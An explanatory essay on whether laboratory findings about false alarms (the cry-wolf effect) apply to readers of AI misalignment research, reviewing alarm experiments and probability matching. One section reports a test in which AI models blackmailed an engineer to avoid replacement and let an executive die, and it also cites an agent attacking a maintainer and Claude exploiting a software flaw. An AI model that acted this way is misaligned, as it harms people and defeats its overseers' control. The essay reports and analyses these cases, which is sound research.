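# Why laboratory findings on false alarms may not carry over to readers of AI safety research

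## The laboratory alarm task and the reader of a misalignment finding

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people respond less to later warnings from the same source. A false alarm is a warning of an event that turns out to be absent. The name comes from the fable of the shepherd boy who shouted about wolves until his neighbours stopped coming. Psychologists have studied the effect since at least the 1980s, mostly because pilots and plant operators work with alarms that are often wrong.

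People also use the phrase in arguments about AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in the field publish misalignment findings, results where an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not want, usually in a constructed test. The worry is that if enough of these findings turn out to be false alarms, people will ignore a later warning that is true.

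Several writers argue that false alarms about AI make people more likely to dismiss later warnings. *The Lemoine Effect* is named after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. It argues that the first person to raise each AI alarm is the most easily alarmed and raises it too early, so people rightly dismiss it, then dismiss it again later because everyone already thinks it is foolish. In the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the writer admits that repeated false alarms about an American president's mental decline lulled him into a false sense of security, and he sees the same thing happening with AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that badly calibrated danger thresholds have this effect too, since false positives erode credibility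 and create pressure to relax standards.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found, across ten studies with 5,342 participants, that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. The samples included AI researchers and local policymakers. If the fear of crying wolf is exaggerated, people may be keeping quiet for no good reason.

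Much of the controlled evidence that false alarms make people stop responding comes from laboratory experiments with alarms. Whether that evidence applies to someone reading about AI depends on what the participants in those experiments did.

### One trial, and the arithmetic behind it

In a typical trial, a participant watches a simulated process without being able to see whether it is safe or dangerous. When an alarm sounds, the participant either does what it advises (compliance) or carries on with other work. The participant wins points for a right choice and loses points for a wrong one. A signal then shows whether the danger was real (outcome feedback), and the next trial follows within seconds.

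Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran a version with 56 students and an imaginary chemical plant. About six containers of finished product reached a checkpoint each minute, and each stayed there for five seconds. A red light meant that the monitoring system had classified the product as faulty, and a green light meant that it had classified the product as fine. The student either sent the container back for rework or let it pass, gaining two points for a right decision and losing two for a wrong one, while also doing mental arithmetic for more points. The points affected the students' pay. In a practice block of 100 containers, a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision. The experimenters then showed each student a table of the alarm's true performance and ran two more blocks of 100 without feedback.

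Two numbers describe the alarm itself. Its hit rate, the share of faulty containers that set it off, was 0.8. Its false alarm rate, the share of good containers that set it off, was 0.4. Neither number answers the question a student faces when the light turns red, which is how likely this particular alarm is to be true. That quantity is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, and it depends on a third number, the base rate: how often the dangerous event occurs, whether or not there is an alarm. Writing *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

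$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all alarms}} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose 5 containers in 100 are faulty. The alarm catches 4 of them (0.8 × 5) and also goes off for 38 of the 95 good ones (0.4 × 95), so 4 of the 42 alarms are true and the PPV is about 0.10. Now suppose 50 in 100 are faulty. The same alarm catches 40 and goes off for 20 of the good ones, so the PPV is 40/60, or about 0.67. Manzey and colleagues produced their five conditions, with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9, by changing how often containers were faulty while keeping the alarm the same.

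Even a much better alarm will be mostly false when the danger is rare. With a hit rate of 0.99, a false alarm rate of 0.05 and a danger that occurs once in a thousand cases, only about 2% of alarms are true. People who warn of improbable catastrophes are in a similar position even when they judge the odds correctly. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an unlikely event usually won't happen even when someone is right to warn of it.

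In the plant, students complied more when the PPV was higher. By the second test block, those whose alarms were true one time in ten responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true seven or nine times in ten responded to almost all. With two points at stake either way, responding to an alarm earns on average 2 × PPV − 2 × (1 − PPV) points, which is above zero only when the PPV is above 0.5. At a PPV of 0.10, students lose an average of 1.6 points for each response and gain an average of 1.6 for each alarm they ignore. Manzey and colleagues accept that ignoring nearly every alarm is a rational choice under these conditions, and the students who did so had correctly learned that their alarms were usually false.

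That conclusion depends on the symmetrical payoff, which few real dangers share. The LessWrong essay describes the opposite case, in which losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless warning, so as many as ninety-nine false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one loss.

### A finding as a reader meets it

One heavily discussed misalignment finding comes from the blackmail study that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published in 2025 under the name "agentic misalignment". Nolan (2025) reported it for *Fortune* in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

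The scenario came from an earlier test of a single model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's researchers placed the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind that decision was having an extramarital affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and they designed the situation so that its only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

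The 2025 study tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated scenarios of this kind. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models also helped with corporate espionage. In the most extreme scenario, a model could cancel an emergency alert that an executive's life depended on, and most models took actions that led to the executive's death.

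The researchers drew strong conclusions from these results. Because models from competing companies behaved alike, they saw a more fundamental risk from agentic language models (models that act through tools as well as answering questions) rather than a quirk of one company's training. They also claimed that the models had chosen blackmail deliberately, as the best available move. But they acknowledged in the same document that they had deliberately limited the options and forced a choice between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer gentler alternatives. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived".

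Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team telling the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the study was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results visceral enough to make the risk real to people who had never thought about it.

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same evaluation, according to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic credits changes in its safety training. Training an experimental model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test cut its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical deliberation to those examples brought the rate to 3%. Training on synthetic versions of such situations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later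 models did. Anthropic concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own.

A small independent check had a similar result. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and none of the 48 runs ended in the harmful action. However, many of the blackmail runs that used the paper's own prompting method stopped while the model was still deliberating, so they are weaker evidence than outright refusals. The paper concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures in newer models from several companies, also in simulations, and described them as early warning signs.

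### Where the two situations differ

A student with the least reliable alarm saw around 42 red lights in every hundred containers, and well over a hundred red lights in one sitting once practice is included. A reader of AI safety research meets far fewer warnings, at least if each finding counts as one. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains misalignment through four cases from three research projects. Someone who read only that primer would meet three or four warnings. The count is much higher if every alarming statement about AI counts as a warning from the same source. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) lists catastrophe headlines, including one in which researchers warn that AI could kill all humans within a decade, and treats them as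 a prominent feature of how the public sees AI. The right count depends on what readers take to be the same source, and they may well group a measured laboratory result with a chief executive's interview.

The students heard a buzzer within seconds and then saw the true figures, but readers of the blackmail study get no such feedback. The study described how models behaved in a fictional company, and it gave no date by which a real model would blackmail a real engineer. The later zero scores do not show whether the warning was false, because they are equally consistent with a danger that never existed outside the test and with a real one that Anthropic's training removed. A commenter on the LessWrong essay makes the general point that when people respond well to a correct warning, the disaster does not happen, and less informed onlookers count the warning as false.

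Some outcomes do reach readers. Lynch and colleagues cite a real incident in which an autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had, among other things, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Such events are scattered, and connecting any of them to a particular earlier warning requires an argument.

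In the laboratory task, students watched the warning light themselves and learned from experience how reliable it was. Most people heard about the blackmail study at second hand or further. Anthropic's researchers wrote it up, Nolan reported it under a headline with the 96% figure, and Musheno retold it for policymakers. Nolan and Musheno both passed on the caveat that the tests were constructed, but a reader who saw only the headline got the number without it. Such a reader also has to decide whose reliability to judge, because the warning comes from a company, a magazine and a research field at once. People who asked the LessWrong writer whether "AI safety people" had cried wolf over one of OpenAI's earlier GPT models were treating the whole field as one source, though the writer knew of nobody who had done so.

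A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. The students presumably had no opinions about the containers of an imaginary plant. After practice, their estimates of how often the alarm was right and wrong were usually close to the actual rates, which the experimenters then told them. Readers of AI research, by contrast, already have opinions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues speakers' arguments about AI risk. Six speakers hold that complacency and denial are delaying safety work, while two hold that fiction and culture produced the fear of AI.

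The PPV formula shows roughly how much this matters if *b* stands for a reader's prior instead of a measured base rate. Suppose two readers agree that a finding would appear 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. A reader who initially gave the danger a 5% probability would raise it to about 10%, while one who started at 50% would raise it to about 67%. They would disagree sharply about the same study, even if neither had ever encountered a false alarm. An observer who saw only the first reader's lack of concern could easily mistake it for the cry-wolf effect.

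### Who the readers are

"Readers" covers at least four groups, and the word compliance means something different for each.

AI researchers comply with a warning by changing what they study or how they train models, and they are the group best able to check it. They can rerun a published scenario, as the team behind *Narration-of-Thought* did, or read the transcripts that Lynch and colleagues put online. In the laboratory, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically when Manzey and colleagues let participants compare each alarm with the underlying data. Making the check more laborious did not change that, but giving participants another task did. Rerunning a scenario or reading transcripts can show researchers whether the models behave as reported, but not whether that behaviour predicts harm outside the test.

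Policymakers comply by writing rules or paying for oversight, and they usually have many other things to do. Musheno thinks they know less about misalignment than about people misusing AI. If so, the blackmail study would be an early warning for many of them, perhaps the first. Mengesha's concern about pressure to relax standards applies most directly to policymakers.

Journalists comply with a warning by running the story. They can question researchers and read the original paper, and their choices determine which warnings the other groups hear about. If editors grew tired of misalignment stories and stopped running them, the public could appear to have lost interest when it was just no longer receiving them.

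Members of the public mostly have nothing to click in response to a finding. They might vote, change how they use a chatbot, or just become more concerned, and they are the least able to check the finding. They may also weigh the stakes differently from the people who warn them. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay illustrated this with the fable. A wolf might be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as the trouble of raising an alarm, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as the trouble of running to help. The shepherd's twentieth false alarm may then be worth raising even though it is not worth the neighbours' while to answer it, and they will not come for the twenty-first even if there is a wolf.

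## How people learn an alarm's reliability from repeated outcomes

The simplest explanation of the cry-wolf effect is that people learn from outcomes. They start with some idea of how often an alarm is right and revise it each time they find out whether it was. In the fable, the shepherd boy's neighbours found out by running up the hill to look for the wolf. Participants in alarm experiments usually find out a moment after they respond.

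### An error-correction rule

Suppose a participant expects 80% of alarms to be true. An alarm sounds and she decides what to do. Then she sees the outcome, which counts as 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it was absent. Her error is the outcome minus her expectation, and she corrects her expectation by some fraction of that error:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \text{rate} \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old estimate})$$

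The rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves her. Here are five alarms, only one of them true, with a rate of 0.2:

| Alarm | Estimate before | Outcome | Error | Correction | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 (no danger) | −0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 (no danger) | −0.64 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1 (danger) | +0.49 | +0.10 | 0.61 |
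| 4 | 0.61 | 0 (no danger) | −0.61 | −0.12 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0 (no danger) | −0.49 | −0.10 | 0.39 |

If one alarm in five continues to be true, her estimate will fall to about 0.2 and stay near it. At 0.2, a false alarm lowers the estimate by 0.04 and a true one raises it by 0.16, so four false alarms offset one true one. She ends up near the alarm's PPV without knowing the base rate or the formula for PPV.

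If the alarm sounds and she never finds out whether the danger was real, the error is undefined, and her estimate stays at 0.80 after one alarm or fifty. If she instead treated the lack of news as an outcome of 0, meaning that there had been no danger, five alarms would lower her estimate to 0.26, even though nobody had shown that any of them was false.

Her best response to the alarm depends on the stakes. If facing the danger unprotected would be five times as bad for her as taking protection, she should protect herself whenever she thinks the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being true. At an estimate of 39%, she should still comply. People can therefore learn that an alarm is often wrong and sensibly keep obeying it.

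### A hundred rounds with the outcome shown

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how this kind of learning depends on the form of the warning. They had 240 students each play 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student received 150 tokens and either paid to be safe or risked losing 100 tokens. Safety cost 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the other half. The computer then drew the outcome and displayed it, whichever choice the student had made. Students earned about $17 for a 45-minute session.

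The students knew that the chance of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. Bolton and Katok split each half into four groups of 30. One group had no other information, one saw the exact probability for the round, one saw only advice ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), and one saw both. The advice was always the choice that would earn the most on average, given that round's probability.

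Paying 75 tokens to avoid losing 100 makes sense only when the chance of a loss is above 75%. Without a forecast, students with the high cost do best by taking the risk every time, so a forecast helps them only when it shows that paying is worthwhile. For students with the low cost, paying is the sensible default, and a forecast helps when it shows that the risk is small enough to take. Bolton and Katok call the choice that goes against the default the "siren" action. The table shows how often students chose it when it was the best choice.

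| | No forecast | Advice only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 75: paid for protection | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Cost 25: took the risk | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |

In the high-cost condition, 62% of students paid for protection when they were advised to without seeing a probability, compared with 88% when they saw the probability the advice was based on. Advice did slightly better than probabilities when the recommendation was to stick with the default (86% compared with 81% in the same condition).

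Bolton and Katok suspected a cry-wolf effect, in which students lose faith in advice when it turns out wrong because it sounds certain, whereas a forecast of 80% allows for the other outcome. They tested this with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a choice, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of making it to the probability of not making it. The regression covered the 18,000 decisions of the 180 students who had forecasts, and included the number of forecasts that had already turned out wrong for that student at each decision.

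In their third model, each additional wrong forecast lowered the log-odds of following a siren forecast by about 0.083. Ignoring the number of rounds played, the log-odds with no wrong forecasts are −1.919 + 3.844 = 1.925, or about 87% compliance. Compliance falls to about 84% after three wrong forecasts (log-odds of 1.676) and 75% after ten (1.095).

The fall from 87% to 75% compares two students at the same point in the game, one of whom has seen many more wrong forecasts. It doesn't show a typical student gradually ceasing to follow warnings, because the same model also has a term for experience, which raises the log-odds of following a siren forecast by 0.023 per round. A student who had seen ten wrong forecasts had typically played about 32 rounds, which add about 0.74 to the log-odds and nearly cancel the 0.83 that the wrong forecasts subtract. When Bolton and Katok left the count of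 wrong forecasts out of the model, compliance with siren forecasts showed no significant trend over the session.

Bolton and Katok also use "false alarm" for any forecast that proved wrong, including advice to take a risk that was followed by a loss, which changes what the 0.083 measures. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as one of the paper's benchmarks implies, the advice in 100 high-cost rounds would be to pay in about 25, unnecessarily in only about 3 of them. It would be to take the risk in the other 75 or so, and a loss would follow in about 28 of those. Roughly nine in ten errors in this condition would then be missed dangers, and the warnings would be right about seven times in eight. Students still ignored 38% of the warnings when they came as bare advice.

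In the low-cost condition most of the errors were false alarms in the ordinary sense, but the siren forecast in that condition was an all-clear. The regression shows that a record of mistakes makes people less willing to abandon their default on a forecaster's advice. This is closely related to the cry-wolf effect, but much of the evidence for it comes from mistakes other than false alarms.

The difference between advice and probabilities remains despite this complication. Each wrong forecast lowered the log-odds by 0.110 for students given only advice and by 0.070 for the others. But the cry-wolf effect probably explains only part of the difference, because in a further model, students given only advice were already less inclined to leave their default before they had seen any wrong forecasts.

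Bolton and Katok then repeated the high-cost advice conditions with 118 students in Texas and found almost the same overall effect (0.080 per wrong forecast). This time they explained to some students how the computer worked out its advice, which reduced the effect of each wrong forecast from 0.093 to 0.056. Showing the probability instead reduced it to 0.034. However, students who had the explanation did not follow the advice significantly more often overall.

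### Salting the roads

A better way to test the effect of false alarms themselves is to vary how easily the alarm goes off. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) did this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, with psychology students playing the manager of a road maintenance company. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in detail. On each of 60 simulated winter nights, a student saw a temperature forecast, decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt, and then saw the actual temperature. An unsalted road that froze cost $5,000. Students could win small cash prizes for finishing with enough of their virtual budget left.

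Most groups also had a computerised adviser that recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. At these prices the best threshold is 20%. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability of frost, and a control group saw only the forecast temperature. LeClerc recruited 388 students and analysed 354, dropping those who seemed not to take the task seriously and those who salted every night.

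All the groups faced the same 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, so the threshold determined how many warnings and mistakes each group saw. The compliance score in the table compares students who had the adviser with students who did not. A score of 1.00 means that the choices of students with the adviser matched its advice no more often than the choices of students without it.

| Threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Frosts missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
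|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Compliance was significantly lower at the 10% threshold than at 20% or 30%, which fits the cry-wolf effect. The effect is modest. *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" to people ignoring weather warnings. Among students who received only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability of frost to the advice at the 20% threshold improved both compliance and decisions.

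Some of the students' disobedience at the 10% threshold was also good judgement. The adviser's eleven extra recommendations were for nights when the chance of frost was below 20%, so salting cost more than the penalty it could be expected to avoid. Compliance was lowest at the 40% threshold, where the adviser gave the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 frosts. LeClerc suggests that the misses made students less willing to follow the advice. Both false alarms and misses can reduce an alarm's credibility, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

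The range of false alarm rates was also narrow, which might help explain the small differences. The proportion of advice that was true ranged from 32% to 47%, whereas the PPVs in the chemical-plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

The two experiments also differed in whether ignoring alarms was rewarded. In the chemical plant experiment, ignoring an alarm that was true one time in ten earned points. In the road experiment, a recommendation at the 20% threshold was true about 36% of the time, so ignoring it saved $1,000 but cost about $1,800 on average. Students who ignored recommendations because of false alarms therefore lost money.

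In an earlier version of the task, where nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. In another of LeClerc's experiments, some students received a block of very inaccurate forecasts before a block of better ones, and their trust did not recover.

Two older experiments measured other signs of learning. According to LeClerc, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people responded more slowly to warnings when the PPV was lower. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants only partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, and they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. So even in a laboratory, people don't always learn as completely as the error-correction rule predicts.

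### Fewer outcomes, or none

Readers of AI research will never go through 60 or 100 rounds. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) comes closer to their situation because its 2,000 UK participants went through only ten. Each round was a season that could turn out normal or extreme. Participants saw a forecast probability, with a warning attached if it was 60% or more, and stated how much of a 500-point budget they would pay for protection. They then learned how the season had turned out, but not what they had earned or lost. Nobody told them how accurate the forecasts were.

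A third of participants received accurate forecasts. Another third had a system that often exaggerated the risk, so false alarms occurred in 48% of the first nine seasons instead of 13%, or about four seasons instead of one. The remaining third had a system that often missed extreme seasons. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups had to come from their earlier experience.

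After a warning in that last season, people with the exaggerating system offered an average of 305 points for protection, compared with 330 for people with the accurate one. About three extra false alarms had reduced their offers by roughly 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. The probability in the forecast mattered considerably more, and even people whose forecasts had often been wrong offered more for protection when the stated risk was higher.

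Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also found that a false alarm in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as one in the last three. Under the error-correction rule with a fixed rate of 0.2, early outcomes should have only about a third of the weight of late ones by the end of the game. The result looks more like a running average, in which each new outcome moves the estimate less than the one before, so that all outcomes end up with equal weight. This analysis was exploratory, so it isn't strong evidence for either version of the rule. If the result holds up, though, a source would not regain people's trust just by waiting for them to forget its false alarms.

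*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to having no outcomes at all. Its 207 participants at the University of Arkansas decided whether to pay $5 for protection against a $20 loss if a ball was black. The experimenters described the warning's reliability, so participants did not have to learn it. The warning was a hint about the ball's colour from a randomly chosen "gremlin" in a group, and participants could see how many of the group were honest and how many always said "black" or always said "white". They stated in advance what they would do after each hint.

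When the group was entirely honest, 83% of people chose to protect themselves after a hint of "black". When some gremlins always said "black", so that false alarms were possible, 81% did, even though the chance of a black ball was then only about 51% on average. Protecting was still usually the right choice at these stakes, so people had little reason to comply less. The result therefore does not show that false alarms do no harm when people only read about them.

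Participants in Ugarov and colleagues' experiment misunderstood what the false alarms implied. A "white" hint from a group that could give false alarms but could never miss a black ball guaranteed that the ball was white. Yet 28% paid for protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when the whole group was honest. Ugarov and colleagues think that participants did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, whose participants experienced the false alarms, did not find this effect. When there was no warning, people with the exaggerating system and people with the accurate one both offered 170 points. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to experience alone. But LeClerc cites research showing that people judge an uncertain event less likely when they have experienced repeated occasions on which it could happen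 than when they have only read its probability. This gives some reason to expect that described and experienced warnings work differently.

Partial feedback is harder to assess. The students in the chemical plant kept using what they had learned after the buzzer stopped, but the experimenters had also shown them the alarm's true record. None of these experiments delayed the outcome by weeks or months or left participants unsure which warning an outcome belonged to. A late outcome could in principle correct an estimate as well as a prompt one if people remember the warning and connect the two, but these experiments don't show whether they do.

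Real weather warnings are closer to those conditions, because people receive few of them and wait hours or days for the outcome. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite several American studies in which people who had experienced more false alarms were less likely to take shelter from tornadoes, but also studies of hurricane and tornado warnings that found no clear effect. LeClerc cites an analysis in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. Most of this research relies on what people say they did, and places with many false alarms differ from other places in many ways, so it can't settle whether false alarms make people less likely to respond.

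How people interpret an outcome also depends on what they know about it. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as well to the next warning. The note gives guidance rather than data. Bolton and Katok's explanation of how the advice worked in general had only a small benefit, but it did not account for any particular mistake.

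### What the rule needs from a reader

The error-correction rule applies to a reader of misalignment findings only if she has an expectation about a source, receives warnings she recognises as coming from it, and learns how each one turned out. She must also be able to match each outcome to its warning, and this must happen often enough to change her expectation.

Someone who read about the blackmail study usually had an expectation and received a warning, but she never learned the outcome. Without an outcome to enter as a 1 or a 0, the rule doesn't change her trust in Anthropic's warnings. If she has since become less responsive, something else must explain it.

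A reader of AI safety research may judge the outcome of a warning herself. She might take a finding about AI blackmail to mean that AI systems will soon start blackmailing people, then count it as a false alarm when she hears of no cases. Her trust would then fall by the same learning process as in the laboratory, even though she had misread what the researchers predicted. The alarm experiments can't show whether many readers do this, because they always told participants what had happened or gave them only a description of the alarm's reliability.

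The advantage of stating probabilities may not carry over either. In the road study, students could base their decisions directly on "a 30% chance of frost." The 96% in the blackmail study is the share of runs in which the model misbehaved inside one constructed scenario, not an estimate of how likely a deployed model is to blackmail anyone. A reader who mistakes it for such an estimate has a much more alarming forecast than the researchers gave, and is more likely to feel misled if nothing happens.

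Readers will occasionally learn a real outcome, for example if researchers show that a widely reported result came from a mistake in the test. The rule then makes a testable prediction. With a rate of 0.2, readers who had thought 80% of such warnings were true would drop to 64%, while those who had thought 20% were true would drop to 16%. The same refutation would reduce trust in the source four times as much among the first group, and surveys that average over all readers could easily miss the loss if most of them were sceptical to begin with.

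## Probability matching and the single judgement

Experimenters have found that people who have learned how often alarms are true commonly respond in one of two ways. In probability matching, a person who thinks 75% of alarms are true responds to roughly 75% of them. In all-or-none responding, people respond to nearly every alarm or to nearly none.

Both patterns describe what a person does over many alarms, and laboratory studies usually measure the cry-wolf effect as a fall in the percentage of alarms that people respond to. A reader who comes across one misalignment finding makes only one judgement, so there is no such percentage to measure.

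### Why matching earns less

Suppose 100 alarms sound, 75 of them true (a PPV of 0.75), and a right decision always earns as much as a wrong one loses. A person who responds to all of them is right 75 times. A matcher responds to 75 and ignores 25, but she can't tell true alarms from false ones, so her choice of which to ignore is effectively random. On average, 56.25 of the alarms she responds to are true (0.75 × 75) and 6.25 of those she ignores are false (0.25 × 25), so she is right only 62.5 times.

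If she responds to a share *r* of the alarms, the share of her decisions that are right is:

$$r \times \text{PPV} + (1-r)(1-\text{PPV}) = (1-\text{PPV}) + r\,(2 \times \text{PPV} - 1)$$

Every extra response therefore changes her average by the same amount, which is a gain when the PPV is above 0.5 and a loss when it is below. She does best by responding to every alarm in the first case and to none in the second. At exactly 0.5, the number of alarms she responds to makes no difference. With the chemical plant's payoffs of two points gained or lost and a PPV of 0.75, someone who responds to every alarm earns an average of 1 point per alarm, while a matcher earns 0.5.

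### Two alarm experiments that seem to disagree

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, set out to demonstrate and measure the cry-wolf effect. They gave 138 undergraduates a mentally demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also differed in urgency, and appeared in green, yellow or red with warning sounds from civilian aircraft cockpits. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded all-or-none.

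*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that also used 138 students and the same three levels of alarm reliability, reports the same split. It adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly.

From these results, matching looks like the normal response to an unreliable alarm. Manzey and colleagues expected to see it in their chemical plant too, at least when the PPV was between 0.3 and 0.7.

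The average response rates in the second test block looked like matching at the lower PPVs, such as 16% at a PPV of 0.1, but individual students responded very differently. Manzey and colleagues classed students as all-or-none if they responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, and 35 of the 56 students did one or the other. The table gives the counts by group, with those for the three lower PPVs derived from the totals and statistical tests in the paper.

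| PPV | Students | Ignored nearly all alarms | Mixed | Responded to nearly all | Average response rate of the mixed students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | n/a |

At a PPV of 0.3, five students responded to almost no alarms, one responded to almost all of them, and five responded to 47% on average. The overall average was about 30%, which looks like near-perfect matching, although few or none of the students may have responded at that rate. The 16% average at a PPV of 0.1 likewise comes mostly from one student who kept complying and four who complied about a fifth of the time. The other seven had almost stopped.

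Most of the mixed students were not strict matchers either, because they tended to respond more often than the PPV would suggest. The difference was statistically significant at every PPV except 0.3, where a test on five people could easily miss a real difference. Mixing also made them less accurate. Someone who responds to 47% of alarms at a PPV of 0.3 is right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all. Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

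At a PPV of 0.5, most of the students responded to some alarms and ignored others. This is not a sign of poor judgement, because responding and ignoring earned the same points on average in the alarm task. However, ignoring alarms left more time for the arithmetic, and the three groups with the lowest PPVs completed more of it than the other two.

It is not clear why about 90% of people matched in one experiment and most responded all-or-none in the other. The difference may depend partly on whether participants could check an alarm before responding. Manzey and colleagues cite a review by Bliss of his own experiments, in which at most 12% of participants responded all-or-none when they could check alarms, compared with up to 52% when they could not. The students in the chemical plant could not check alarms. They also had a long practice block and knew the exact odds, which could have helped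 them see that a fixed policy was best.

The plant's simplicity may also have exaggerated both extremes. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that responding took only a few clicks, whereas responding to a real alarm is often a lot of work, so compliance at high PPVs may be higher than it would be with real alarms. The equal penalties for the two errors may have made it easier to ignore alarms at middling PPVs.

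### What repetition, payment and feedback do to matching

Matching also turns up in choice experiments that have nothing to do with alarms. In a typical one, participants predict each roll of a ten-sided die with seven green sides and three red sides, and earn a small sum for each correct prediction. The best strategy is to predict green every time, which is right on 70% of rolls on average, but many people predict green on about seven rolls in ten.

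Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that people matched even when real money was at stake and the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Once someone described the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many matchers rated it as better. Matchers also scored lower on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. Elsewhere, Koehler and James write that matching is 58% accurate at 70/30 odds. They explain that it is irrational because each time a matcher predicts red, he takes a 30% chance of a prize when he could have had a 70% chance of the same prize.

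In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) studied what moves people away from matching. In their second experiment, 100 Australian students predicted 300 rolls of a simulated die and earned two cents for each correct prediction. Half of them first read a hint that described both strategies and asked which would win more money. In both the hint and no-hint groups, half of the students saw the result of every roll, and the others saw none until the end.

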